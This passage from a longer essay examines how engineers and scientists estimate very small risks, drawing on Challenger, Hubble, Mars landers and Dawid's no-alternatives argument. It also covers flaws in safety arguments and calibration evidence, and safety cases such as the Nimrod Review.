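A margin can mislead people who don't understand how a part fails. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at as little as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at the lower figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

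The 24 earlier flights were far too few to support the managers' figure. They showed, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the probability of failure on each flight was below about 12 per cent. The chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights was 22 per cent by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by the managers'. The loss therefore made the engineers' estimate about 900 times more credible relative to the managers'. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

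On space shuttle flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster joints, in one case eroding a seal to a depth of one third of its radius. NASA claimed a safety factor of three because a seal in an experiment had not failed until it was cut three times as deep. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. Nobody understood the erosion well enough to know that it would stop at a third on the next flight. Each successful flight nevertheless made the damage seem more acceptable, and NASA launched Challenger on an unusually cold morning, when the rubber was too stiff to seal the joint properly.

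After the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in April 1990, astronomers found that its main mirror could not focus properly. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the mirror very precisely to the wrong shape, leaving its edge too flat by about two thousandths of a millimetre. A lens in the optical instrument that guided the polishing was about 1.3 millimetres out of place. Staff then used the same instrument to check the finished mirror, so the check missed the error.

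A cheaper, less precise instrument had indicated the fault before launch, but staff trusted a more precise one and dismissed the result. The cheaper instrument could not measure the finest details of the surface, but it was accurate enough to reveal an error this large. Its main advantage was that it did not share the misplaced lens. When two independent tests disagree by more than their normal errors, at least one has a fault, and the faulty one may be the more precise one. NASA could still correct the problem after launch because the shuttle could reach Hubble, and astronauts installed corrective optics in December 1993.

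### How first attempts have gone

Earlier first attempts provide a check on these calculations. Between 2006 and 2023, seven young American companies launched their first small orbital rockets: Falcon 1, Electron, LauncherOne, Rocket 3, Alpha, RS1 and Terran 1. None reached orbit on its first flight. Larger new American rockets did much better. Atlas V, Delta IV, Falcon 9, Antares, the Space Launch System, Vulcan and New Glenn all reached orbit on their first flights, between 2002 and 2025, but Starship broke up about four minutes after its first launch in 2023.

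Seven of these 15 rockets succeeded, but the combined success rate of about half describes neither group. Most of the larger rockets came from organisations with more money and experience. SpaceX, for example, built Falcon 9 after learning from Falcon 1. Experience does not guarantee success, however. The first Ariane 5 failed less than a minute into its flight in 1996.

The record of Mars landings depends just as much on who attempted them. These figures cover landers that reached Mars by the end of 2025, excluding small probes that travelled with them.

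| Built by | Attempts | Landed and worked |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 9 |
| Soviet Union | 4 | 0 |
| Europe | 2 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 1 |

One of the Soviet landers reached the surface but stopped transmitting within two minutes. The only American failure, Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably resulted from an interaction between parts that each worked on their own. The jolt of the legs unfolding most likely made their sensors signal a landing, so the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers could have found the fault by testing the legs, sensors and software together.

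The 1/(n + 2) rule for failure-free records has a version for records that include failures. After s successes in n attempts, it estimates the next attempt's chance of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the next American lander, this is 10/12, or 83 per cent. Using all 17 landing attempts gives 11/19, or 58 per cent. The American record is the better starting point for an American lander, but it covers ten machines of several designs over 45 years, so engineers should adjust the estimate for what they know about the new one.

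These records also reflect how much risk people chose to take. A rocket company that can build another rocket may sensibly launch one with an even chance of failing, because the flight will reveal problems faster than more work on the ground. Falcon 1 failed three times before reaching orbit in 2008, but its record does not show how reliable a first flight could be if its builders had only one attempt. NASA had more to lose with its Mars landers, and its first uses of three very different landing methods all worked: Viking's engines in 1976, Pathfinder's airbags in 1997 and the crane that lowered Curiosity on cables in 2012.

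A record of this kind is most useful when it contradicts a calculation. Suppose a new rocket company uses a fault tree to calculate that its first flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the seven earlier companies had faced the same risk, the chance of all seven failing would have been 1 in 10²¹. The new company would need to explain what it had done differently. Until it did, the most likely explanation would be that its fault tree left out most of the ways the rocket could fail. For an attempt as new as the Trinity test was in 1945, there may be no record of similar enough attempts to check the calculation against.

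## Support for a theory before it has been tested

The calculations and physical limits described so far rely mostly on tested theories. Sometimes a decision depends on a theory that people cannot decisively test, or whose first real test would be the attempt itself. People may still have reasons to trust such a theory.

Philosophers have argued about this mainly in connection with string theory, which describes the basic constituents of nature as tiny strings and would cover both gravity and quantum physics. The strings need extra dimensions that are too small for any practicable collider to observe, yet many physicists have trusted the theory for decades. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, defends three reasons for this kind of trust:

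- Scientists have searched hard for an alternative and found none.
- Similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed once someone tested them.
- The theory explains things that its inventors did not design it to explain.

Dawid calls such support *non-empirical confirmation* because it comes from facts that the theory itself does not predict. For example, string theory does not predict that physicists will fail to think of a rival to it. He asks only whether a theory is *viable*, meaning that it agrees with all the data people could collect within some range of conditions.

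All three reasons support the theory indirectly, by suggesting that few other theories could fit the existing data. If that is true, searches for rivals will usually fail, the theories scientists choose will often succeed, and each theory will probably have to solve several problems. Dawid gives less weight to a theory's beauty or a famous physicist's gut feeling, because nobody can measure these well or point to observations that connect them with success.

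His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles can have mass. Physicists trusted it long before they discovered the Higgs particle in 2012, largely because they could find no other way to account for the data.

### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that a failed search for rivals can make a theory more probable. A rival must fit the existing data, meet the same theoretical requirements and make different predictions. Changing the value of one constant does not create a new rival. The proof has five assumptions:

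1. If people already know how many rivals exist, learning that a search found none tells them nothing more about whether the theory is viable.
2. The number of rivals is independent of how hard the problem is for scientists.
3. More rivals never make a search less likely to find one, and a harder problem never makes it more likely to.
4. More rivals never make the theory more likely to be viable.
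5. People give some credence to at least two different numbers of rivals, and the smaller number makes both a failed search and a viable theory more probable.

Let yₖ be the credence that k rivals exist. Let tₖ be the probability that the theory is viable if they do, and fₖ the probability that the search finds none of them. After a failed search, credence in the theory rises by the sum of

yᵢ × yₖ × (tᵢ − tₖ) × (fᵢ − fₖ) / P(search finds none)

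over every pair of numbers in which i is smaller than k. Neither bracket can be negative, by the third and fourth assumptions, and the fifth makes at least one term positive. With suitable extensions of the assumptions, the result holds even if there might be infinitely many rivals, as long as people are not certain of it. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proved a more general version that does not need the second assumption.

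Suppose scientists think a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or five. If it has none, they give it a 0.9 chance of being viable, since the only theory anyone could construct might still be wrong. If it has five, they divide the 0.9 equally among the six theories, which leaves 0.15 for this one. Their search for rivals is certain to find nothing if there are none, and has a 0.4 chance of finding nothing if there are five.

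Before the search, their credence in the theory is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.525. The search has a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 chance of finding nothing. If it finds nothing, their credence that no rivals exist rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.714, and their credence in the theory rises to 0.714 × 0.9 + 0.286 × 0.15, or about 0.69. More searches that find nothing could bring it closer to 0.9 but not above it.

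### Weak searches, hard problems and selective records

The result depends heavily on how well scientists searched for rivals. If they had barely looked, with a 0.9 chance of missing all five, their credence would rise only from 0.525 to about 0.545. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) observes that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best of the known alternatives. This is much weaker than claiming that it has no rivals, especially in a field where few people work on anything else. Supporters who want to use the lack of rivals as evidence should therefore want other people to search for alternatives.

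A thorough search can also fail because the problem is too hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and scientists would miss all five rivals 10 per cent of the time if it is easy and 70 per cent if it is hard. Their average chance of missing all five is still 0.4. If they start with only a 10 per cent credence that the theory has no rivals, they learn more from a failed search about their own limits than about the theory. Their credence that the problem is hard rises from 0.5 to about 0.79, while their credence in the theory rises from 0.225 to about 0.31. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

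Dawid solves this by combining the arguments. If theories without known rivals have usually succeeded in a field, a shortage of possible rivals would explain their success, but the difficulty of the problems would not. Their success therefore makes a failed search for rivals stronger evidence for the next theory.

Estimating a theory's chance of success from the record of earlier theories requires a complete record, including failures. Suppose historians list ten earlier theories that had no known rivals, and nine of them succeeded. The rule applied to Mars landers, (s + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next such theory an 83 per cent chance of success. If the historians had forgotten ten others that failed, the correct figure would be 45 per cent.

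Nowry (2024) argues in a master's thesis that Dawid's reasoning would have supported Henri Poincaré's theory of the aether, a medium that physicists once thought carried light but have since rejected, just as well as it supports string theory. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) makes a related criticism of naturalness, the preference for theories whose constants need no fine adjustment. It accepts that naturalness has a real record of success, but denies that this record supports the conclusion that defenders of naturalness want to draw.

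Other critics doubt that the theorem achieves much. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof cannot persuade an empiricist who does not already accept non-empirical confirmation. Tushar Menon objected in a seminar talk that Dawid had not shown that the increase in probability is more than negligible. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that in a successful research field, people can plausibly start with credences that make the increase significant. The reply is fair, but it means that much of the support comes from tests of other theories in the field, as Dawid accepts.

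Recent papers use the argument cautiously. *Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle* (2025) applies it to theories of gravity but still calls experimental testing the gold standard. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) considers superdeterminism, the proposal that experimenters' choices of what to measure are not independent of the things they measure. It finds that superdeterminism falls far short of being the only viable option, partly because its supporters have not made clear what it would achieve or how it compares with its rivals.

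### How far such support can go

The physicists Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, accused Dawid of "moving the goalposts" by letting theoretical discoveries replace observations. They pointed out that physicists may not have found the alternatives, and that gravity may not need to share a theory with the other forces. Someone who gave the second possibility a 0.5 chance of being true could give a theory that unifies gravity with the other forces at most a 0.5 chance of being viable, however long physicists searched for rivals without finding any.

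Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, writes that supporters of string theory and of loop quantum gravity, a competing approach that he helped to develop, both call their theory "the only game in town". Each group is right if its assumptions are true, so the lack of rivals cannot show which assumptions to accept.

Rovelli also lists predictions by string theorists that turned out to be wrong. The best known is that the Large Hadron Collider would find the particles predicted by supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner. He is right that if finding them would have made string theory more probable, not finding them must make it less probable. He thinks its probability should have fallen dramatically, but the size of the fall depends on how strongly the theory predicted the discovery. Suppose physicists had a credence of 0.5 in the theory, and the particles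 could not exist if it was false. If the theory gave the collider a 50 per cent chance of finding them, the failure should lower their credence to about 0.33, but if it gave only a 10 per cent chance, to about 0.47. According to *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026), physicists' average credence in supersymmetry has fallen, but many are as confident as before.

Dawid answers part of this criticism by explaining that he uses "confirmation" in the Bayesian sense, where it means any increase in a theory's probability, however small. He says that non-empirical evidence has never conclusively established a theory in any science, and he does not expect it to do so in physics. He compares such evidence to testimony, which can be good evidence even though it is better to look for oneself.

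In a letter published by Inference, he also argues that scientists make the same kind of judgement about theories they have tested. To trust such a theory in new conditions, they must assume that no unknown rival fits the old data but makes a different prediction. This is his best reply, because it shows that scientists still need to consider rivals after testing a theory.

Rovelli would reply that the difference in degree is what matters. People trust their lives to Newton's mechanics every day, but he thinks no sensible person would trust theirs to a prediction of string theory. His conclusion is reasonable, but he misapplies physicists' "five-sigma" standard when he gives the Higgs particle a credence of 99.9999 per cent because its discovery met that standard. The standard describes how rarely chance alone would produce such data, which is not the probability that the particle exists.

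### Galileo's falling bodies

Some thought experiments seem to settle a question about nature without any new observations. Aristotle's theory implied that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a musket ball to a cannonball. On this theory, the slower musket ball should slow the cannonball, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannonball alone. But the pair is also heavier, so it should fall faster. Galileo concluded from this contradiction that all bodies fall at the same speed.

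The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996, revised 2023) describes two opposing explanations of how thought experiments can teach us about nature. James Robert Brown thinks that Galileo gained new knowledge from a thought experiment without drawing it from new or old data, although such knowledge can be mistaken. John Norton thinks that every thought experiment is an argument from premises learned from experience, and that the imagined scene may help people follow the argument but does not strengthen it.

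Stephen Law, in an essay for the John Templeton Foundation, accepts that the contradiction refutes Aristotle's theory but denies that it shows what the balls will do. Galileo's conclusion requires further premises, such as that speed depends only on weight and that two joined bodies always fall at a speed between their separate speeds. Two balls of equal weight tied together must then fall as fast as one. Adding more balls one at a time cannot change the speed either, so a hundred tied together fall as fast as one.

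Someone can avoid this conclusion by denying that speed depends only on weight. In an electric field, for example, the acceleration of a charged ball depends on its charge divided by its mass. If we tie a ball that accelerates quickly to one that accelerates slowly, the pair accelerates at an intermediate rate, with no contradiction. Gravity could have worked similarly, and people needed experiments to learn that it does not. This favours Norton's view, at least for Galileo's positive conclusion.

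Thought experiments can also mislead because nobody has yet imagined the right alternative. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite by imagining someone throwing a spear at its edge. If the spear flew on, there was no edge, and if it bounced back, something must lie beyond. But space could be finite and still have no edge, as a circle has a finite length but no end.

### What Einstein already knew

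General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is the favourite example of a theory that succeeded through reasoning. When asked how he would have reacted if observations of the 1919 solar eclipse had contradicted the theory, Einstein reportedly said he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct.

In his 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky defends Einstein's confidence in general relativity before the 1919 eclipse observations tested it. To pick one theory out of 100 million equally plausible ones, a scientist needs evidence that favours it by a factor of about 100 million, which raises its probability only to about a half. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must have had at least this much evidence to single out the right equations, so he probably had enough to be very confident before the eclipse.

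Einstein had a lot of evidence when he developed general relativity. Experiments had shown with great precision that gravity accelerates different materials equally. Newton's theory was accurate for most planets, so any replacement had to give almost the same results for weak gravity. Astronomers had also known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. Later measurements put the difference at about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) points out that Einstein checked his work against Mercury's orbit as he developed the theory, and that there were other theories of gravity at the time. General relativity is therefore a poor example of a theory that succeeded without data or rivals.

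Yudkowsky also leaves out the theories that Einstein singled out by mistake. In 1911, Einstein calculated that the Sun would bend passing starlight by a little under one arcsecond, about half the correct value. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a theory with the wrong equations, which explained only about 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds. Einstein nevertheless told his friend Michele Besso in March 1914 that he no longer doubted the theory, whatever that summer's eclipse might show. War and clouds prevented observations that could have contradicted him. He gave up the equations in the autumn of 1915 and revised their replacements twice that November before reaching the final ones.

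Einstein was as sure of the wrong theory in 1914 as he later was of the right one. He had better reasons the second time, because the final theory accounted for Mercury's orbit. But no one could have told from his confidence alone which theory to trust. He reached the right one partly by trial and error on paper, where mistakes only delayed him. An engineer with only one attempt who had to rely on his 1914 prediction would have been wrong by a factor of two.

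The example is also selective. Ellis and Silk list elegant theories that turned out to be wrong, including Lord Kelvin's idea that atoms were vortices and Fred Hoyle's theory of a universe that had always existed. A fair estimate of how often reasoning succeeds would have to count these too.

### Pursuing a theory and staking something on it

In the example with five possible rivals, the failed search for rivals left about a 31 per cent chance that the theory was wrong. By the threshold for acting, people could rely on the theory only if failure would do less than about 2.2 times as much harm as success would do good. Even a perfect search would raise that limit only to nine times. If the harm were 10,000 times the good, no search would be enough unless people were already about 99.99 per cent confident that a theory without rivals would be viable.

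The support may also be too general to guide action. Dawid and colleagues note that physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism as a principle but had no particular trust in any specific version of it. An engineer usually needs a specific prediction, such as how much a part will expand or how much energy a reaction will release.

Choosing which theory to study requires much less confidence. If the benefit of a research project would be worth 20 times the resources it uses should the theory be right, a credence above 5 per cent is enough to justify the project, and scientists can try another theory if this one fails. Dawid thinks physicists also have reason to care whether a theory is probably viable, because the aim of their field is knowledge. Rovelli agrees that scientists have always used non-empirical arguments to choose and develop theories, and objects only to treating them as a substitute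 for tests.

An untested theory can also be a good reason not to act. Suppose physicists have a 1 per cent credence in a theory that predicts an experiment would destroy the Earth. If the loss would be 10,000 times the benefit, the highest acceptable risk is about 0.01 per cent. A 1 per cent risk is a hundred times that, even though a 1 per cent credence is far too low to establish the theory.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) discusses decisions in which the evidence does not settle which theory is right. People can sometimes avoid relying on one theory by choosing an action that would be safe under all of them. Giddings and Mangano took a similar approach to the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that the Earth would be safe whether or not microscopic black holes decay.

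## Errors in the argument itself and how review reduces them

Arguments based on physical limits, fault trees and proofs all depend on correct reasoning. If the reasoning contains a mistake, the real risk may be much higher than the calculated one. This matters most when the calculated risk is tiny, because the chance of a mistake may then be far larger than the calculated chance of failure.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes this possibility into account. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

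P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound is also one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is unsound then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the figure in the assessment.

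Lowering the calculated risk further would hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, one of the two physicists who analysed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example would lower the total risk by only about 0.1 per cent. To reduce it substantially, people would have to reduce the chance of a mistake in the argument, or show that the catastrophe would be improbable even if the argument failed.

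A mistake could also have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but when an estimate is one in a billion, nearly all other possible values are higher, so a mistake is more likely to have made it too low. Cautious inputs do not correct for something the model omits. The designers of Castle Bravo could have chosen the most pessimistic figure for every reaction in their model and still missed the lithium-7 reaction, which the model left out.

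### How often arguments contain mistakes

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues began with the rate at which journals retract scientific papers. One study of a medical database found that about 6 papers in 100,000 had been retracted, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

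"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, model and calculations, because each can fail separately. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but an incomplete model. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program supplied numbers in imperial units to another designed for metric ones. If an argument has a 99.9 per cent chance of using an adequate theory, a 99 per cent chance of an adequate model given that theory, and a 99.5 per cent chance of correct calculations, it has about a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a flaw.

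To estimate how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to be careful. Studies implied that staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Ord and colleagues thought that people who assess risks were probably more reliable, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggested an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for a simple calculation. Small error rates can add up in a long argument. The CERN group's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake, which is far higher than the group's limit on the risk itself, 2 in a billion per year.

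These figures are rough, and many mistakes leave the conclusion intact. A slip that changed a probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million would rarely affect a decision. Ord and colleagues partly allow for this by asking whether a theory or model is adequate for its purpose, not whether it is exactly right. But rates of retraction and dosing errors do not measure inadequacy in that sense, so someone who uses them for P(not A) is counting some harmless mistakes and should choose a lower value for P(X | not A).

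### What to believe if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues consider P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, the hardest number to estimate. They use the Large Hadron Collider as an example. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and 6.5 billion people were at risk, the chance of a flawed argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given the flaw would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only 1 in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument, and wanted more analysis before the collider ran.

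One way to estimate the probability of an outcome if the argument is flawed is to ask what people would have believed without the argument. Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes a statistical model that puts a politician's chance of re-election at 999,999,999 in a billion. If the model is flawed, people have no reason to move far from their starting credence, which Alexander takes to be 50 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of a flaw therefore lowers the politician's chance of winning to about 99.5 per cent. More generally, an argument that people are 99 per cent confident in can lower their credence in a disaster by a factor of at most about a hundred.

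A lottery is different because the extreme probability is the starting credence, so a flaw in the argument does not take us back to a higher one. If a billion people each have one ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and Alexander sees no need to raise that figure to allow for the possibility that he has misunderstood the lottery. Someone may have rigged the draw, but there is no particular reason to think they rigged it for Bob.

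Whether the collider resembles the election or the lottery depends on how plausible the disaster was to begin with. If someone started with a credence of 1 in 100 that the collider would destroy the Earth, a safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would leave a risk of about 1 in 100,000. If they started with one in a million, the risk would be about one in a billion. Better calculations within the same argument could not remove this difference, so people would have to discuss the starting credences, for example by asking whether anyone had a good reason to expect the disaster.

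Ord and colleagues used a similar point to answer the objection that their method would forbid everything. Although nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, there is no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also applied the method to their own paper. If there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and the original one-in-a-billion estimate should stand, the overall risk in their first example would still be about one in ten million.

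### Whether extreme confidence can be justified

*Advancing Certainty*, by the blogger komponisto, argues that people worry too much about overconfidence. It responds to a test proposed by Yudkowsky, who asked whether he could make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and make about one mistake. He thought he could not. Komponisto found the test misleading because it makes people imagine someone tired who is bound to slip up, and preferred to imagine a computer calculating probabilities from one's evidence, since a credence should measure the strength of that evidence.

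On this view, doubts about a model need reasons, just as the model does, and past errors in science are not reason enough. We know why Kelvin was wrong about the Earth's age and can avoid his mistake, so his failure is weaker evidence against present calculations. Komponisto thought it was more dangerous to take an unsupported prediction of disaster seriously than to be too sure the disaster would not happen.

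One reader replied that a person who makes an error in one calculation out of 100,000 should not assign probabilities below 1 in 100,000, because others could profit by betting against them. Another asked whether the same rule would make people too hopeful about winning the lottery. A third answered that the test requires a million statements, each with its own reasoning. A million predictions that a ticket will lose all rely on the same simple reasoning, so there is only one chance to get it wrong.

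A measured rate of error is evidence even when nobody can point to the next error, though Komponisto is right that a vague feeling of unease is not. Learning from Kelvin removes one kind of mistake but reveals little about how many others remain, just as fixing a bug in a program reveals little about the bugs that testers have not found. A better guide is how often people still find flaws in arguments that experts have recently accepted. Ord and colleagues note that Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety argument ignored survivorship. Correcting the flaw barely changed the conclusion, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

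### How often people are wrong when they feel sure

In their 1977 study *Knowing with Certainty*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two causes of death was more common, and had them state the odds that they had chosen correctly. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were right only 81 to 88 per cent of the time. At a million to 1, they were right 90 to 96 per cent of the time, which means they were wrong at least once in 25 answers rather than about once in a million. Many were willing to bet money on their stated odds.

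The participants were not experts analysing a system they had studied for years, so engineers' error rates may differ from theirs. People can also become well calibrated. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American weather forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rained about 30 per cent of the time. But forecasters make many similar forecasts and learn the next day whether they were right. Someone who gives a one-in-a-million chance of disaster for a new machine has had no such practice with probabilities that small.

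Physicists have also been too sure of their measurements. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), by Max Henrion and Fischhoff, compared past estimates of physical constants with later, more accurate values and found that the later values fell outside the stated margins of error too often. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is now about 299,792.5, so he was wrong by about four times the margin he stated.

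Birge's value seemed secure because several measurements from the preceding years, made by different methods, had agreed closely. The measurements may have agreed because physicists search harder for mistakes when a result differs from the accepted value, and stop when it matches. If so, each new measurement depended partly on the earlier ones, and someone who treated them as independent would have become more confident of the wrong value with each result.

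### When a second argument helps

Ord and colleagues say that a risk can be shown to be tiny even though any argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument can make the remaining doubt much smaller. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million.

Most of the improvement disappears if the arguments share an assumption, as it does when backups share a cause of failure. If half of each argument's risk of error comes from one theory that both rely on, the second argument only halves the risk, to about 1 in 2,000, instead of reducing it a thousandfold. A third argument that did not use the theory could still reduce the risk greatly.

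Giddings and Mangano's three arguments about black holes are partly independent, so an error in one would not necessarily undermine the others. The first two are that black holes would decay and that any stable ones would keep their electric charge. Both depend on how quantum physics works near a black hole, so if the first turned out to be wrong, we should also doubt the second. The third argument, based on white dwarfs, adds more confidence than the second because it depends on different physics and on stars that astronomers can see.

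Repeating a calculation has a similar limit. A second team working from the same equations may catch an arithmetical slip but will probably not notice that the equations omit a reaction. A team that starts from the original question has a better chance of finding the omission. Ord and colleagues recommend both kinds of check, and suggest testing whether a method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. For example, a method that predicts the wrong number of small asteroid impacts would be a poor guide to large ones.

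### A tested system beside one that may be perfect

The Knight and Leveson experiment showed that engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two separately written programs. In 2012, Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby showed that engineers can sometimes multiply two other numbers. They considered a system with a complex channel A, which engineers have tested extensively, and a backup channel B, which is simple enough that it may have no faults. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.

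Let p be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let b be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is some demand on which it would fail. Since B can fail only if it is imperfect, the probability that the whole system fails is at most

p × b

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system will fail at most once in 100,000 demands.

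This multiplication is valid because whether B is perfect does not depend on which demand arrives. A difficult demand may make two imperfect programs fail together, but it cannot make a perfect program imperfect. The result is an upper limit because it assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The simple formula requires engineers to know p and b, and in practice they have only beliefs about them. One mistake could make both beliefs wrong. If both teams worked from a specification that omitted a dangerous situation, A might fail in that situation however well it had done in tests, and a proof of B might have shown only that it met the faulty specification. Littlewood and Rushby suggest giving a separate credence, C, to the possibility that both channels are certain to fail. The limit then becomes

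C + (1 − C) × p × b

If C is 1 in 1,000, the limit in the example rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 990. Looking for shared assumptions would then be far more useful than testing A further.

Engineers also need evidence for b. Failure-free tests alone can't provide it, so engineers would have to rely on B's simplicity, on a proof, or on how often similar programs later turned out to contain faults. The backup must also not act when it shouldn't, because a device that can shut down a lander's engine in an emergency could cause a crash by shutting it down at the wrong time.

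### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have to write down how each piece of evidence supports their conclusion, which gives reviewers something definite to check. For example, the engineers of a Mars lander might argue as follows.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The engine will keep running until the lander reaches the ground. |
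| Argument | The software stops the engine only when a sensor in a leg signals contact, and the sensors do this only on the ground. |
| Evidence | Engineers pressed each leg against a plate hundreds of times, and its sensor signalled contact every time. |
| Defeater | The jolt of the legs unfolding might also make a sensor signal contact. |

A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument. This one, that the jolt of the legs unfolding could trigger the contact sensors, describes the probable cause of the loss of Mars Polar Lander. More tests with the plate would not answer it, because the sensors would pass those tests whether or not the jolt affected them. The engineers could answer it by unfolding the legs at full force with the software running, or by programming the software to ignore contact signals until the lander was close to the ground. The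 second solution would raise the new question of how the software would know the lander's height if the radar failed.

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby introduced a stricter approach, *Assurance 2.0*, in 2020. They want each step, wherever possible, to follow with certainty from the claims beneath it, so that the doubts appear as claims people can examine. In the example, the conclusion follows if both parts of the argument are true. But the claim that the sensors signal contact only on the ground needs its own evidence, which the plate tests do not provide.

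Reviewers also ask how strongly each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. If a sensor affected by the jolt would trigger in nine out of ten unfolding tests, it would pass a single test with a probability of 0.1, while a sound sensor would almost certainly pass. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the sensor is sound by about ten. The plate tests do not change those odds.

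Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to search for defeaters, answer them, and record any doubts that remain. Searching for defeaters discourages engineers from collecting only favourable evidence. They should stop when they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. But they can answer only the objections that somebody raises, and nobody can be sure that the search was thorough enough.

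### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft about a year before the fire, and Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have identified the danger.

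Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The document was full of errors, and BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. Another company, QinetiQ, was supposed to review the work as an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do so properly.

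He still thought safety cases could be useful. He recommended calling them "risk cases", to remind engineers to look for danger, and making them short and easy to understand. He also wanted the people who operated a system to help write its case. These changes make sense, because a long document written by outsiders can look impressive even if nobody has checked the parts that matter. But a short case can also be wrong, and engineers can still fail to look for faults under the new name.

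### Whether review finds errors

No good controlled comparison has shown that safety cases prevent accidents. Nancy Leveson pointed out in 2011 that there was little evidence comparing them with other methods. She also warned that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages them to overlook evidence that it is not. The industries that use safety cases and have good safety records also have experienced staff, strict rules and long histories of learning from accidents, which could help explain those records.

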